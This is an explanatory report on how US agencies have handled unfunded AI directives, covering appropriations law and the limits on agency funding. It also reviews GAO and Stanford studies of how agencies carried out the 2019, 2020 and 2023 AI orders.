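# What happens to government AI directives that arrive without money or staff

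## How can a government order AI work without paying for it?

An unfunded directive is an instruction from a president, a legislature or a central office that tells a public body to do something without providing new money or posts. An underfunded directive comes with some money, but less than the task should cost. Governments have issued many unfunded directives about artificial intelligence. They have told agencies to write plans, list the AI systems they use, appoint responsible officials, draft technical standards and test new models, and have often left the agencies to find the staff.

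Most of the examples come from the United States, where presidents have made much of AI policy by order but Congress controls the money. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 AI requirements in force in July 2025 that covered or affected the whole federal government. They came from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. It can report that an agency has missed a requirement, but it cannot make the agency comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issues binding guidance to agencies and prepares the president's budget, so the people who assign AI tasks work beside the people who decide what funding to request. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical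 standards, and is assigned a good deal of federal AI work. NIST houses the government's AI testing centre, which the Biden administration founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called CAISSI.

### Who orders and who pays

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. A valid order has the force of law and needs no vote in Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, 2024). However, it cannot authorize spending beyond what Congress has appropriated, and the next president can revoke it.

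The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and even a presidential pardon cannot override that limit. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations* (Stiff, 2020) describes the case of a man named Knote, whose property the government seized and sold during the Civil War. President Andrew Johnson later gave him a full pardon, but the Supreme Court held in 1877 that the pardon did not entitle him to the proceeds of the sale, because they were already in the Treasury and Congress had not voted to release them. Under the same rule, the president can order an agency to test AI models, but only Congress can add money for the work.

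Congress can order work and then fail to pay for it because it normally legislates in two steps. As Saturno (2023) explains in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, an authorization defines what an agency may or must do and may name a sum that Congress could later provide, while an appropriation lets the agency commit and pay out money for stated purposes. A law that "authorizes" $50 million for an AI programme therefore gives the programme no money. GAO's *The Legal Framework*, a chapter of its manual on appropriations law, describes an authorization as "basically a directive to Congress itself", which Congress may follow, exceed or ignore when it votes the money. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, so the legislators who create an AI duty are usually not the ones who would have to find the funds.

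An agency that receives its task by executive order rather than by statute may also lack an authorization for later funding. Saturno notes that under House rules, an order does not by itself count as an authorization unless it derives from a statute.

An agency is still legally obliged to do work it cannot afford. Courts have held since the nineteenth century that Congress does not repeal a duty merely by appropriating too little money for it. But if Congress expressly denies money for a purpose, the agency must leave the work undone, even if an earlier law required it.

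Officials cannot make up for missing funds by spending in advance, because the Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to spend or commit more than Congress has appropriated, or to commit the government to a payment before the appropriation exists. According to GAO's *Antideficiency Act*, the law also bars them from accepting voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. Penalties include suspension without pay, dismissal, fines and prison. Someone running an AI programme therefore cannot sign a contract for computing power in the hope of a later budget, or simply let willing engineers work for free.

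Presidents usually close their orders with a clause telling agencies to carry them out "subject to the availability of appropriations". In an executive order the clause changes little in law, since the president could not have released unappropriated money anyway, but it gives officials who lack funds a respectable reason to do less. In a statute the same phrase can matter a good deal. An agency told that it "shall" do something still owes the work when the money runs out, unless the statute adds the phrase and so makes the duty depend on the money. It is less clear how far the clause protects an agency that has money in a general account but would rather spend it on something else. Courts offer little help there, because they generally let the agency decide how to divide a lump sum.

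### The budget year

The US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 began in October 2025. Congress is supposed to pass 12 appropriation acts before each fiscal year starts, and agencies must commit the money before the year ends unless an act provides otherwise. Agencies begin preparing their budget requests well over a year before the fiscal year starts, while AI orders commonly set deadlines of 90 or 180 days. Even if Congress were willing to fund an order, it would often approve the money after the deadline had passed.

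Congress also often misses the deadline for its regular spending acts. It then usually passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that holds agencies at about their existing funding and generally does not let them start new activities. If it passes neither, funding lapses and the affected agencies must stop most work, with exceptions such as protecting human life. A continuing resolution makes a new AI task harder to fund because the previous year's budget set aside no money for it. Axios reported in January 2024 that agencies faced dozens of deadlines from President Biden's October 2023 AI order while operating under a continuing resolution.

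When an agency does get money, it often gets a lump sum. NIST's main research account, which supports six laboratories, holds about $1.1 billion, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for a larger CAISI. The appropriations committees publish an explanatory statement alongside the final act to show how they expect an agency to divide such a sum. "No less than $10 million" for a programme sets a minimum, while "up to $10 million" sets only a maximum, so an agency that spent $4 million would be within it. CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 was worded as "up to".

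Figures in an explanatory statement do not bind an agency unless the act states them or, in GAO's view, expressly incorporates them. An agency that departs from them does so, in Stiff's phrase, "at the peril of strained relations with Congress". That risk is a deterrent because the same committees write the next budget.

### What an agency can do without new money

The lump sum is an agency's largest source of freedom. Shifting money between two appropriation accounts is a transfer, and an agency needs a law that permits it. Shifting money within one account is reprogramming, which agencies may generally do on their own. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993) the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a clinical programme for children in the Southwest and use its staff for a nationwide service, although the agency had repeatedly told Congress that the programme was continuing. Agencies can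 still mistake a transfer for a reprogramming. GAO describes how the United States Information Agency took $4.6 million for an exhibition from its account for building radio facilities and called this a reprogramming. GAO found the label wrong and the spending improper, because Congress had not provided the radio money for exhibitions.

Reprogramming is one of several ways an agency can handle a task that arrives without funds. Some add capacity, and others only change what the agency delivers or when.

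| What the agency does | Legal basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the task to someone's existing job | The ordinary appropriation for salaries | The task must fit the purpose of that appropriation, and the person's old duties remain |
| Borrows staff | Intergovernmental Personnel Act for people from universities, states and some nonprofits; "details", or temporary loans, for federal employees | Outside assignments normally last two years, with an extension possible; a free detail must generally serve the lending agency's purposes too |
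| Moves money within an account | The agency's discretion over a lump sum | Another activity loses the money, and Congress can require notice by statute |
| Sells work to other agencies | The Economy Act | The buyer needs money that it may lawfully spend on that work |
| Borrows from the Technology Modernization Fund | A 2017 law that created a central fund for improving government technology | The project must fit the fund's purpose, and the agency normally has to repay |
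| Accepts gifts in kind, such as equipment or computing time | A statute that lets the agency take gifts, or a cooperative research agreement | The ban on voluntary services still applies outside such authority |
| Issues a draft | Its general power to publish and consult | A draft settles nothing, and finishing it takes more staff time |
| Delivers late | None, if the deadline is binding | A court may compel overdue action that a statute requires; executive orders rarely give anyone a right to sue |
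| Does nothing | None, if the duty is binding | Pressure from the White House, Congress or auditors |

CAISI has borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. IFP notes that the loan predates the centre's present tasks and had a narrower purpose, which is typical of loans from a fund with its own aims. It also judges that borrowed staff and sales to other agencies would be too piecemeal to support even a minimal version of CAISI. IFP is an advocate here, but its judgement fits the limits in the table: detailed employees return to their own agencies, and agencies that pay for work choose it to meet their own needs. IFP is more hopeful about NIST's research account, about 70 percent of which it considers flexible, though any money moved from there would come out of other NIST work.

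An agency can also charge fees. NIST charged companies $1,000 to join the consortium around its AI Safety Institute, and industry sources told Axios that this was a way to offset costs. But agencies generally cannot fund themselves through fees. To keep them dependent on Congress, the Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires them to deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, unless another law lets them keep it.

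### Kinds of directive and deliverable

Whether an agency has failed to carry out a directive depends partly on whether the directive uses "shall", which creates a duty, or "should", which makes a recommendation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists recommended actions, so an agency that ignored one may displease the White House but would not be breaking a rule.

Some binding directives are also easier to enforce than others. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court held that Congress could give an executive official a specific duty, in that case crediting mail contractors with money owed to them, and that courts could compel the official to perform it. Executive orders usually state that they create no right enforceable in court, so enforcement is left to the president and OMB, who eventually turn to other matters.

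The deliverables that directives require vary widely in cost. An agency can finish some by issuing a text or naming a person, while others need staff year after year. The requirements that GAO collected include both sorts. Agencies had to publish an AI strategy by 30 September 2025 and have a chief AI officer, a post that an existing official can hold alongside another job. They also had to prepare an inventory of their AI uses every year, and NIST had to keep its framework for managing AI risks up to date. A few weeks of existing staff's time may be enough for a strategy. Testing each important new model as it appears takes permanent staff and computing power, and the work never ends.

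Documents are also easier to check than ongoing work. Anyone can see whether a plan is on an agency's website, but few outsiders can tell whether its staff are monitoring AI systems as ordered. A count of publicly verifiable deliverables is therefore biased towards documents and can miss an agency's unpublished work.

### The main US directives since 2019

GAO's chronology runs to July 2025. The government's own website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists later executive orders.

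- February 2019: President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative and required agencies with regulatory powers to plan how they would regulate AI.
- December 2020: Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on agencies' own use of AI, which introduced the use case inventories. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month.
- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. GAO put its requirements at over 100, and a Stanford tracker that Axios cited put them at 150. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
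- January to April 2025: Trump signed Executive Order 14179, calling for an AI action plan and new OMB rules. OMB issued two memos in April, one on using AI and one on buying it.
- July 2025: The White House published the AI Action Plan, and Trump signed further orders, including one on ideological neutrality in the AI models that agencies buy.
- November and December 2025: Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to scientific research, and signed an order against state AI laws that he considered obstructive.
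- June 2026: Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported. A memo that month pressed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.
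- September 2026: Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents and communications, a change that Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, described.

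## Did agencies carry out the first US AI orders of 2019 and 2020?

By late 2022, people outside government could confirm that agencies had carried out about a quarter of the duties in the first major US directives on AI. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) looked for public evidence that agencies had followed each instruction in three of these directives.

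The three directives were Executive Order 13859, Executive Order 13960 and the AI in Government Act. The first, from 2019, dealt mainly with AI in the wider economy. The other two, from December 2020, dealt with agencies' own use of AI.

### How the study counted

The researchers treated every instruction that a federal body "shall" do something as a separate duty. They counted 46 and set one aside because its deadline had not yet arrived. They sorted the other 45 into duties with a deadline, duties to produce something without a deadline, and ongoing duties such as "shall consider" or "shall pursue", which often had no concrete product. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources and coded each duty as implemented, not implemented or unknown.

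The coding favoured the agencies. A report that came out a year late still counted as implemented, as did an ongoing duty with strong public signs of activity. If a directive did not require public reporting and the responsible body had published nothing, the researchers generally coded it "unknown" rather than "not implemented".

Their headline finding is that they could verify fewer than 40 percent of the duties. The actual share was well below that, at 12 of 45, or 27 percent. (The paper gives 11 at one point, but its detailed tables add up to 12.)

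| Duties | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By directive** | | | | |
| Executive Order 13859 (2019) | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act (2020) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **By type of task** | | | | |
| With a deadline | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Something to produce, no deadline | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Ongoing | 4 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
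| **All duties** | **12** | **26** | **7** | **45** |

Many outcomes are unknown largely because of how the directives were written. A duty to "consider" AI when planning a budget may leave no public trace, and it has no date by which an agency can be said to have failed. This is why all seven recorded failures were duties with deadlines. The researchers could verify about the same share of duties with deadlines (7 of 26) as without (5 of 19). In the two executive orders, duties with deadlines did somewhat better than the rest, but none of the four deadlines in the act produced a verified result.

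Two central offices were responsible for four of the seven failures. OMB had not published a roadmap of its planned AI guidance or the memo the act required on how agencies should buy and use AI. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs federal personnel policy, had apparently not sent Congress a plan for an AI "occupational series", the job classification that agencies use to define and fill posts. It also had not created the series or estimated how many AI staff each agency would need. The other three failures involved agency AI plans, AI use case inventories, and a further set of plans that agencies could not write until OMB issued its memo.

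Some of the successes are less impressive because the work predated the requirement or came late. The only duty in the act that the researchers could verify was the creation of an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to other agencies. GSA had opened the centre in autumn 2019, more than a year before the act required it. Of the other deliverables, a report on cloud computing for AI research came about 16 months late, and a request for public comments on access to federal data came about two months late.

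### How one late memo delayed the agency AI plans

The 2019 order gave OMB 180 days, until about August 2019, to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI. Agencies with regulatory powers then had another 180 days to publish a plan for following that guidance. If everyone had kept to the schedule, the plans would have appeared in early 2020.

OMB published a draft in January 2020, five months after the final version was due, and took comments until March. It issued the final memo, known as M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, more than 15 months late. The agencies' 180 days started only then, so their deadline moved to 17 May 2021, after a new president had taken office. NIST acted faster on the same order, which told it to write a plan for federal work on AI standards. It published the plan in August 2019 after consulting other agencies and companies and holding a workshop with more than 400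 participants.

The memo came with a template for each agency to list the laws that let it regulate AI, the AI-related information it collected from the firms it regulated, the high-priority uses of AI, the regulatory barriers to those uses, and the regulatory actions it was planning. The memo did not name the agencies that had to respond. The order applied to "implementing agencies" with regulatory authority. The heads of a White House committee on AI were supposed to choose those agencies, but the committee never published a list.

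Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the committee which agencies were covered and got no answer, so they drew up their own list of 41. It included cabinet-level departments and agencies, the 19 independent regulators and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). By November 2022, 36 of the 41 (88 percent) had not posted a plan.

A year later, in December 2023, GAO published an audit of 23 large civilian agencies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which oversees the committee, told the auditors that 14 of the 23 were implementing agencies, but it had never told the agencies themselves. OSTP officials said that any agency with a member on the committee should have known. Two agencies told GAO that they did not know whether they were on the list of implementing agencies, and another said only that it "appears to be" on it.

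The 88 percent figure therefore depends on an uncertain list of agencies. In GAO's sample, only six implementing agencies reported having regulatory authority over AI. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Justice had plans by September 2023, while Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation did not. Four of six agencies without a plan is better than 36 of 41, but still poor. GAO's group of six may also be too small, since GAO relied on what agencies said about their own powers and left out nearly all the independent regulators.

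The four agencies gave GAO different reasons. Agriculture said its AI work was largely internal research. Homeland Security had set up a working group but had no date for finishing. Transportation's plan was under review by other agencies. Only Interior cited a lack of resources. Transportation submitted its plan to OMB in April 2024, almost three years after the deadline.

HHS wrote by far the fullest of the five plans that were public in 2022. It listed 11 laws that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, 32 active collections of information, 12 priority uses, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. HHS had a head start because it had already written an AI strategy and a handbook on trustworthy AI, and its Food and Drug Administration had an action plan for medical devices that use AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs named 14 priority uses, such as identifying patients at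 risk of suicide, and three privacy laws as barriers, but no powers to regulate AI or planned regulatory actions. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no powers, barriers or planned regulation, though it mentioned some AI uses that might help its own work. USAID had nothing to report under any heading, and the Department of Energy entered "None" for every question.

These thin answers led Lawrence and colleagues to doubt that every agency had seriously looked for its regulatory powers. However, Energy, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency and USAID told GAO that they had no regulatory authority over AI. If that is right, a nearly empty form was an honest answer, and four of the five published plans came from agencies with little regulation to plan.

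### The first AI use case inventories

The 2020 order required civilian agencies, apart from independent regulators and intelligence bodies, to compile and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Classified and sensitive uses were exempt, as was most research. The council of agencies' chief information officers told agencies to submit their first inventories by 22 March 2022, and the order gave them 120 days after completing an inventory to publish it.

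Again there was no list of covered agencies, so the researchers started from a government sourcebook and identified 220. The order also did not specify whether an agency without any AI had to say so, which meant that a missing inventory might indicate only that the agency had nothing to report. The researchers therefore narrowed the sample twice, first to agencies with more than 400 employees, and then to those where an earlier study had found AI in use or under consideration in 2019.

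| Agencies counted | No inventory, sub-agencies counted separately | No inventory, sub-agencies grouped under their parent |
|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known AI uses | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the fairest test because those agencies very probably had something to list. About half of them had published nothing by November 2022, eight months after the submission date.

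Published inventories also had obvious gaps. The Department of Homeland Security omitted the facial recognition system that its Customs and Border Protection agency uses on travellers entering and leaving the country, although the agency had described the system in privacy assessments and on a dedicated website. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices and laboratories, but another office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said it had no relevant uses, despite evidence that it did.

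Coverage then improved, at least among large agencies. Several, including the Treasury and the Department of Education, posted an inventory or an explanation after the Stanford researchers released a first version of their findings in December 2022. By the time of the audit, 20 of GAO's 23 agencies had submitted inventories to OMB and the other three reported having no AI uses. It is hard to know how much the study contributed, since Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a defence law at about the same time. Together, outside attention and a firmer legal duty seem to have been enough to get the documents published.

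GAO found missing or wrong information in 15 of the 20 inventories, which together listed 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. Agencies had not stated the stage of development for 346 uses. Nine agencies had included a total of 277 research projects that should have been left out. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Officials blamed staff errors and differing readings of the instructions, among other things.

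The five inventories with complete entries came from Education, Justice, the National Science Foundation, OPM and the Social Security Administration. Together they listed only 19 uses, so there were few entries to complete. An inventory with complete entries could still leave out systems. Lawrence and colleagues noticed that the Social Security Administration had omitted an anti-fraud system for which it had published a privacy assessment, although the system may not have been fully in operation.

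### What GAO found unfinished in 2023

GAO also checked other duties in the same directives, and its findings correct the Stanford count in both directions. OPM sent Congress its plan for an AI occupational series in December 2021, seven months late, so one of the seven tasks counted as failures had been completed late. The 2020 order had told OPM to list the government's staff rotation programmes and recommend how they could spread AI expertise. The Stanford researchers had coded both tasks as unknown, but GAO found that OPM had completed neither by September 2023.

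OPM had not created or updated an occupational series for AI either. It had identified the skills that AI posts require in a July 2023 release, but had not estimated the number of AI posts or forecast future needs. Its officials explained that they doubted a single series made sense, because AI work spans many occupations, and that competing legislative priorities had delayed the decision.

OMB's largest unfinished duty was the memo on buying and using AI. Under the act, a draft was due in June 2021 and the final version in September 2021. OMB did not publish a draft until November 2023, after President Biden's AI order had given it a new task on the same subject. In the meantime, agencies could not write the plans the act required, because those plans had to follow the memo. The earlier agency AI plans had been delayed in the same way, but for less time.

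GAO concluded that 10 of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them and 12 had met some. The remaining one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was exempt. Results varied a good deal by task:

- All 23 agencies had named an official responsible for AI. Most of these officials already held another senior post, such as chief technology officer or chief data officer.
- All 20 agencies with AI uses to report had prepared an inventory.
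- Ten of those 20 had a plan for keeping the inventory up to date and for fixing or retiring AI systems that broke the order's principles. Two more had a partial plan and eight had none.

Naming an official is one of the easiest things a directive can require, and every agency did it. Writing a plan to fix or retire systems takes more work, because someone has to examine each system first. Agencies without a plan gave different reasons. Commerce and Interior had decided that their uses already complied. Education, HHS, the Treasury and OPM said that work was planned or under way. GSA was waiting for the next executive order, which shows how a new directive can become a reason to put off an old one.

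GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Its tracking page, with notes that run to August 2024, lists four as closed:

- GAO accepted Biden's October 2023 order as the roadmap that OMB owed, because it contained a list of OMB's planned guidance with deadlines.
- OPM completed its two tasks on rotation programmes with a memo in February 2024.
- Transportation submitted its plan for regulating AI.

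The other 31 recommendations were still open, including all 15 that told agencies to correct their inventories, though agencies had acted on some of them. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but sent no copy, so GAO could not close that recommendation. By May 2024, OPM had estimated and forecast the number of AI jobs in government, leaving only the occupational series unfinished. By then OMB had met most of its obligations on the AI memo, but it had not supplied the template for agency plans that the act required.

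### Skills, leadership and vague wording

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), the first version of the study, blamed the results on "a leadership vacuum and capacity gap". In the 2023 paper, Lawrence and colleagues argue that agencies lacked technical experts, committed leaders and enough staff, and that vague directives made these problems worse. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry.

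The strongest evidence for this explanation concerns vague wording. Nobody had told agencies whether they were covered, and the definition of AI was broad enough for one office to list dozens of scientific tools while another left out facial recognition. OSTP's unshared list, which came to light only after the paper was published, also supports this point.

The evidence on staff and skills is more indirect. Earlier research had linked vacancies and heavy workloads to slow rulemaking, which makes it plausible that staffing mattered here too, and agencies with more than 400 employees did publish inventories more often than the full group. But large agencies are also more likely to use AI and to be closely watched by OMB. Of the agencies the order covered, 22 also fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law that gave OMB more authority over agencies' financial management, and 17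 of those had published an inventory or declared that they had no AI uses. The paper suggests that the council of chief information officers may have had trouble reaching agencies outside its membership. It also cites a possible sign of the White House's influence, which is that all but one of the agencies known to have published after December 2022 fall under the 1990 law. Both explanations concern leadership and coordination more than resources.

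They also acknowledge other possible causes. President Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so agencies may have doubted that it would last. Some agencies may have complied where it suited them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supplied 36 of the 49 uses in the Commerce Department's inventory, and a long list may have helped it make the case for more AI funding, which it later received. The authors found few comparable studies outside AI, so agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields.

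The count misses unpublished work and gives every duty the same weight, even though a government-wide memo on buying AI is far more important than a request for comments.

The main limitation on the question of money is that the researchers collected no figures on what the duties cost, what agencies spent on them or how many people worked on them. They say agencies may see the requirements as "unfunded mandates", but they call on Congress to pay for staff and expertise only if capacity is the cause. The reasons officials gave GAO are also inconclusive. Officials seldom mentioned resources, but a two-year review of a plan may be a sign of too few staff. Some of the failures, though, clearly had little to do with budgets. OSTP had already decided which 14 agencies the 2019 order covered, and could have told them by email.

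## Did the 2023 US AI order do better, and why?

Agencies carried out President Biden's October 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, faster and more openly than they had carried out the directives of 2019 and 2020. Most of the tasks they finished quickly involved writing documents, appointing people or setting up committees. A hiring drive and a shared computing programme also started quickly, but staff cuts in 2025 undid much of the hiring.

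The order left the rules for agencies' own use of AI to OMB. It gave OMB 150 days, and OMB issued the rules on the last of them, 28 March 2024, as memo M-24-10. These were the memo's main duties:

| Duty | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | Every agency | 27 May 2024 |
| Set up an AI governance board | The 24 major agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act | 27 May 2024 |
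| Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency neither uses nor expects to use AI covered by the memo | Every agency | 24 September 2024, then every two years until 2036 |
| Publish a strategy for using AI more widely | The 24 major agencies | 28 March 2025 |
| Publish an expanded AI use case inventory | Every agency outside the intelligence community; Defense did not have to list individual uses | Every year |

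### Did agencies meet every deadline?

On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that agencies had completed more than 100 actions, all on schedule. In July, it had said that agencies had completed every task due by then on schedule.

GAO's findings seem to support this. In September 2024, GAO reported that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined. Nine months earlier, it had found that fewer than half the agencies it audited were meeting all their duties under the older directives.

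However, GAO had chosen requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across government, and had clear deliverables. This excluded vague duties and long projects. Three of the 13 required the White House or OMB to set up a council or task force, and most of the rest called for guidance, a review or a plan. Two only required an office to consider something. The board of the Technology Modernization Fund, for example, had to consider giving AI projects priority. GSA officials told GAO that the board had done so verbally at two meetings in November 2023. The fund later invited proposals, and six agencies had submitted them by June 2024.

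GAO also gave full credit for late and unfinished work. GSA owed a framework for speeding up the security approval of cloud-based AI tools by January 2024, but issued it on 27 June. For OMB's required instructions on AI use case inventories, GAO accepted a set from early 2023, predating the order, together with a draft update. The scoring is defensible because GAO was checking whether agencies had done the work, not when. But the late framework contradicts the White House's claim about deadlines, unless the White House was counting an earlier draft.

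After 90 days, the White House listed 21 requirements as due and completed. Using public evidence, Stanford researchers could confirm 11 of them, judged eight to be in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two (Stanford HAI, *Transparency of AI EO Implementation*, 2024). By day 180, they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent (Stanford HAI, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*). They last updated their tracker in June 2024, so it does not test the claim about the full year.

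Agencies may well have done some of the work that outsiders could not confirm. The Department of Homeland Security had a good reason not to publish agencies' assessments of the risks AI poses to critical infrastructure. The Department of Transportation had less excuse for the lack of public evidence about its AI working group. The White House said the department had set one up, but the researchers found nothing more specific to show that it existed. GAO could confirm more because agencies gave it internal evidence, such as the invitation to the first meeting of the council of Chief AI Officers.

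Some instructions were also easy to complete because of how the White House worded them. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, the order told the Commerce Department to "propose" rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers that train large AI models. Commerce could comply by publishing a proposal, which binds no company. The Department of Energy had to draw up a plan for AI testing tools, but had to carry it out only as far as "available appropriations" allowed.

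### Chief AI Officers and compliance plans

The fullest study of the duties that applied across government, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It covered 266 agencies and sub-agencies. The researchers searched agency websites, the government's AI.gov site and search engines, much as a member of the public would, and counted what they found by 20 October 2024. They also interviewed some Chief AI Officers anonymously and read agencies' budget requests for fiscal 2025.

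All 24 major agencies named a Chief AI Officer by the deadline. Nine of the 11 other independent agencies with at least 1,000 employees had publicly announced one. Across all 266 bodies, only 80 (30 percent) had done so, partly because of confusion over whether each sub-agency needed its own officer. Among parent agencies, the share was 76 percent. Some agencies may also have told OMB whom they had chosen without announcing it.

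Of the 80 known officers, 71 (89 percent) were dual-hatted, meaning they already had another main job, most often as chief information officer or chief data officer. Only the Department of Justice appointed someone from outside government, a professor of computer science. Forty-five of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but few of those had specialised in AI. One officer told the researchers that even the council of Chief AI Officers knew too little about AI.

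Some officers defended dual-hatting as a practical answer to tight deadlines and small budgets. An existing official knows the agency's systems, and a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. At large agencies, though, officers said a dedicated post would help, because the volume of AI work and questions from Congress, auditors and reporters could overwhelm someone with two jobs. The 89 percent figure is therefore more worrying for large agencies than for small ones.

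The compliance plans also appeared quickly. Nineteen of the 24 major agencies published theirs on time, and the other five did so within weeks. Six of the 11 large independent agencies published either a plan or a statement that they used no covered AI, three of them on time. Of these 35 large agencies, 30 (86 percent) published a plan or statement, but only 22 (63 percent) met the deadline. Among all parent agencies, 55 of 86 (64 percent) published one.

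### Why "12 percent then, 86 percent now" misleads

Wang and colleagues compare the 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had published an AI plan under the 2019 order. The figures cover different tasks and different groups of agencies.

| | Agency AI plans, 2019 order | Compliance plans, 2024 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the agency would regulate AI | How the agency would manage its own AI |
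| Agencies counted | About 40 that researchers believed the order covered, including 19 independent regulators | The 24 major agencies and 11 large independent ones |
| What counted as compliance | A published plan | A published plan or a statement that the agency used no covered AI |
| Time between deadline and count | About 18 months | 26 days |
| Share that complied | 12 percent | 86 percent |

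Most of these differences favour the later figure. Large agencies have more staff for such work and closer ties to OMB. Many agencies on the earlier list may have had no power to regulate AI, and so little reason to write a plan. In 2024, an agency without AI could comply with a short statement. Timing favours the earlier figure, since agencies had far longer to publish those plans before anyone counted them.

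A fairer comparison uses only the 24 major agencies, which include all five that had a plan in 2022. If the 2019 order covered all 24, 21 percent had complied in 2022. If it covered only the 14 on OSTP's list, at most 36 percent had. In 2024 the share was 100 percent. Agencies therefore got much better at publishing the plans OMB asked for, although the 2024 plan may have been easier to write.

### What the plans contained

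Forty-two agencies published a plan, and the other 13 published a statement. OMB had given agencies a template, which Wang and colleagues reconstructed from wording that recurred across the plans. They turned it into 58 yes-or-no questions and checked each plan against them.

| What the plan included | Agencies, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| An AI governance body | 37 (88%) |
| A process for collecting AI uses from the whole agency | 31 (74%) |
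| At least one barrier to responsible use of AI | 28 (67%) |
| Internal guidance on generative AI | 25 (60%) |
| Safeguards and oversight for generative AI | 14 (33%) |
| Details of how those safeguards work | 9 (21%) |
| A new team focused on AI | 5 (12%) |

Agencies reported five common barriers:

- **Money.** The Commerce Department called AI governance a "broadly unfunded" requirement, and small agencies in particular had little to spend on AI.
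- **Staff.** Agencies lacked people with AI skills and needed to train the ones they had.
- **Computing.** Several had trouble getting AI tools or were waiting for security approval of cloud services, the process that GSA's late framework was meant to speed up.
- **Data.** They had difficulty finding and checking data for AI models, and worried about privacy and security.
- **Unclear rules.** The Treasury complained that federal definitions of AI and its acceptable uses kept changing.

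Few plans explained how the agency would prevent harm from generative AI. Among the exceptions, the Social Security Administration blocked most employees from outside generative AI services to protect sensitive data, and the State Department required a person to review everything such tools produced. An agency could have safeguards that its plan left out, because the memo did not require plans to cover every item in the template. Even so, agencies were much more willing to describe their committees than their safeguards. In the interviews, the researchers also saw a risk of "compliance theater", in which officials focus on following the rules and neglect the leadership the new post was supposed to provide.

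### Did agencies ask for money?

Most agencies did not ask for money specifically for AI. Wang and colleagues found AI activities in the fiscal 2025 budget requests of 94 of the 266 agencies, and reported that the other 65 percent had made no specific request. But they had found budget documents for only 240 agencies, and 61 percent of those had made no specific request. Only 60 of the 94 gave AI its own budget line. The rest included it in wider technology spending or named no sum.

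Outside the Department of Defense, agencies requested little money or staff for their Chief AI Officers. Those that asked for money to run these offices wanted $270,000 on average, which would probably pay for one or two experienced people. Defense wanted $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. Only 20 agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and those outside Defense wanted between one and nine posts each.

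These figures may reflect the budget calendar more than what agencies wanted. By the timetable in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), agencies started on their fiscal 2025 requests in spring 2023, half a year before Biden signed the order and a year before OMB issued its memo. Agencies could also use their ordinary budgets, without mentioning AI, to pay for an officer who held two posts.

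The requests were small, so new money probably doesn't explain why agencies did better than in 2019 and 2020. Management is a more plausible explanation. Stanford HAI credited the order with setting clearer tasks, deadlines and reporting requirements, and with naming who was responsible for each task. A new White House AI Council met every four to six weeks to coordinate the work. OMB delivered its memo on time, supplied a template and told every agency to post its documents at the same kind of web address. OMB's delays had held up the agencies under the earlier directives.

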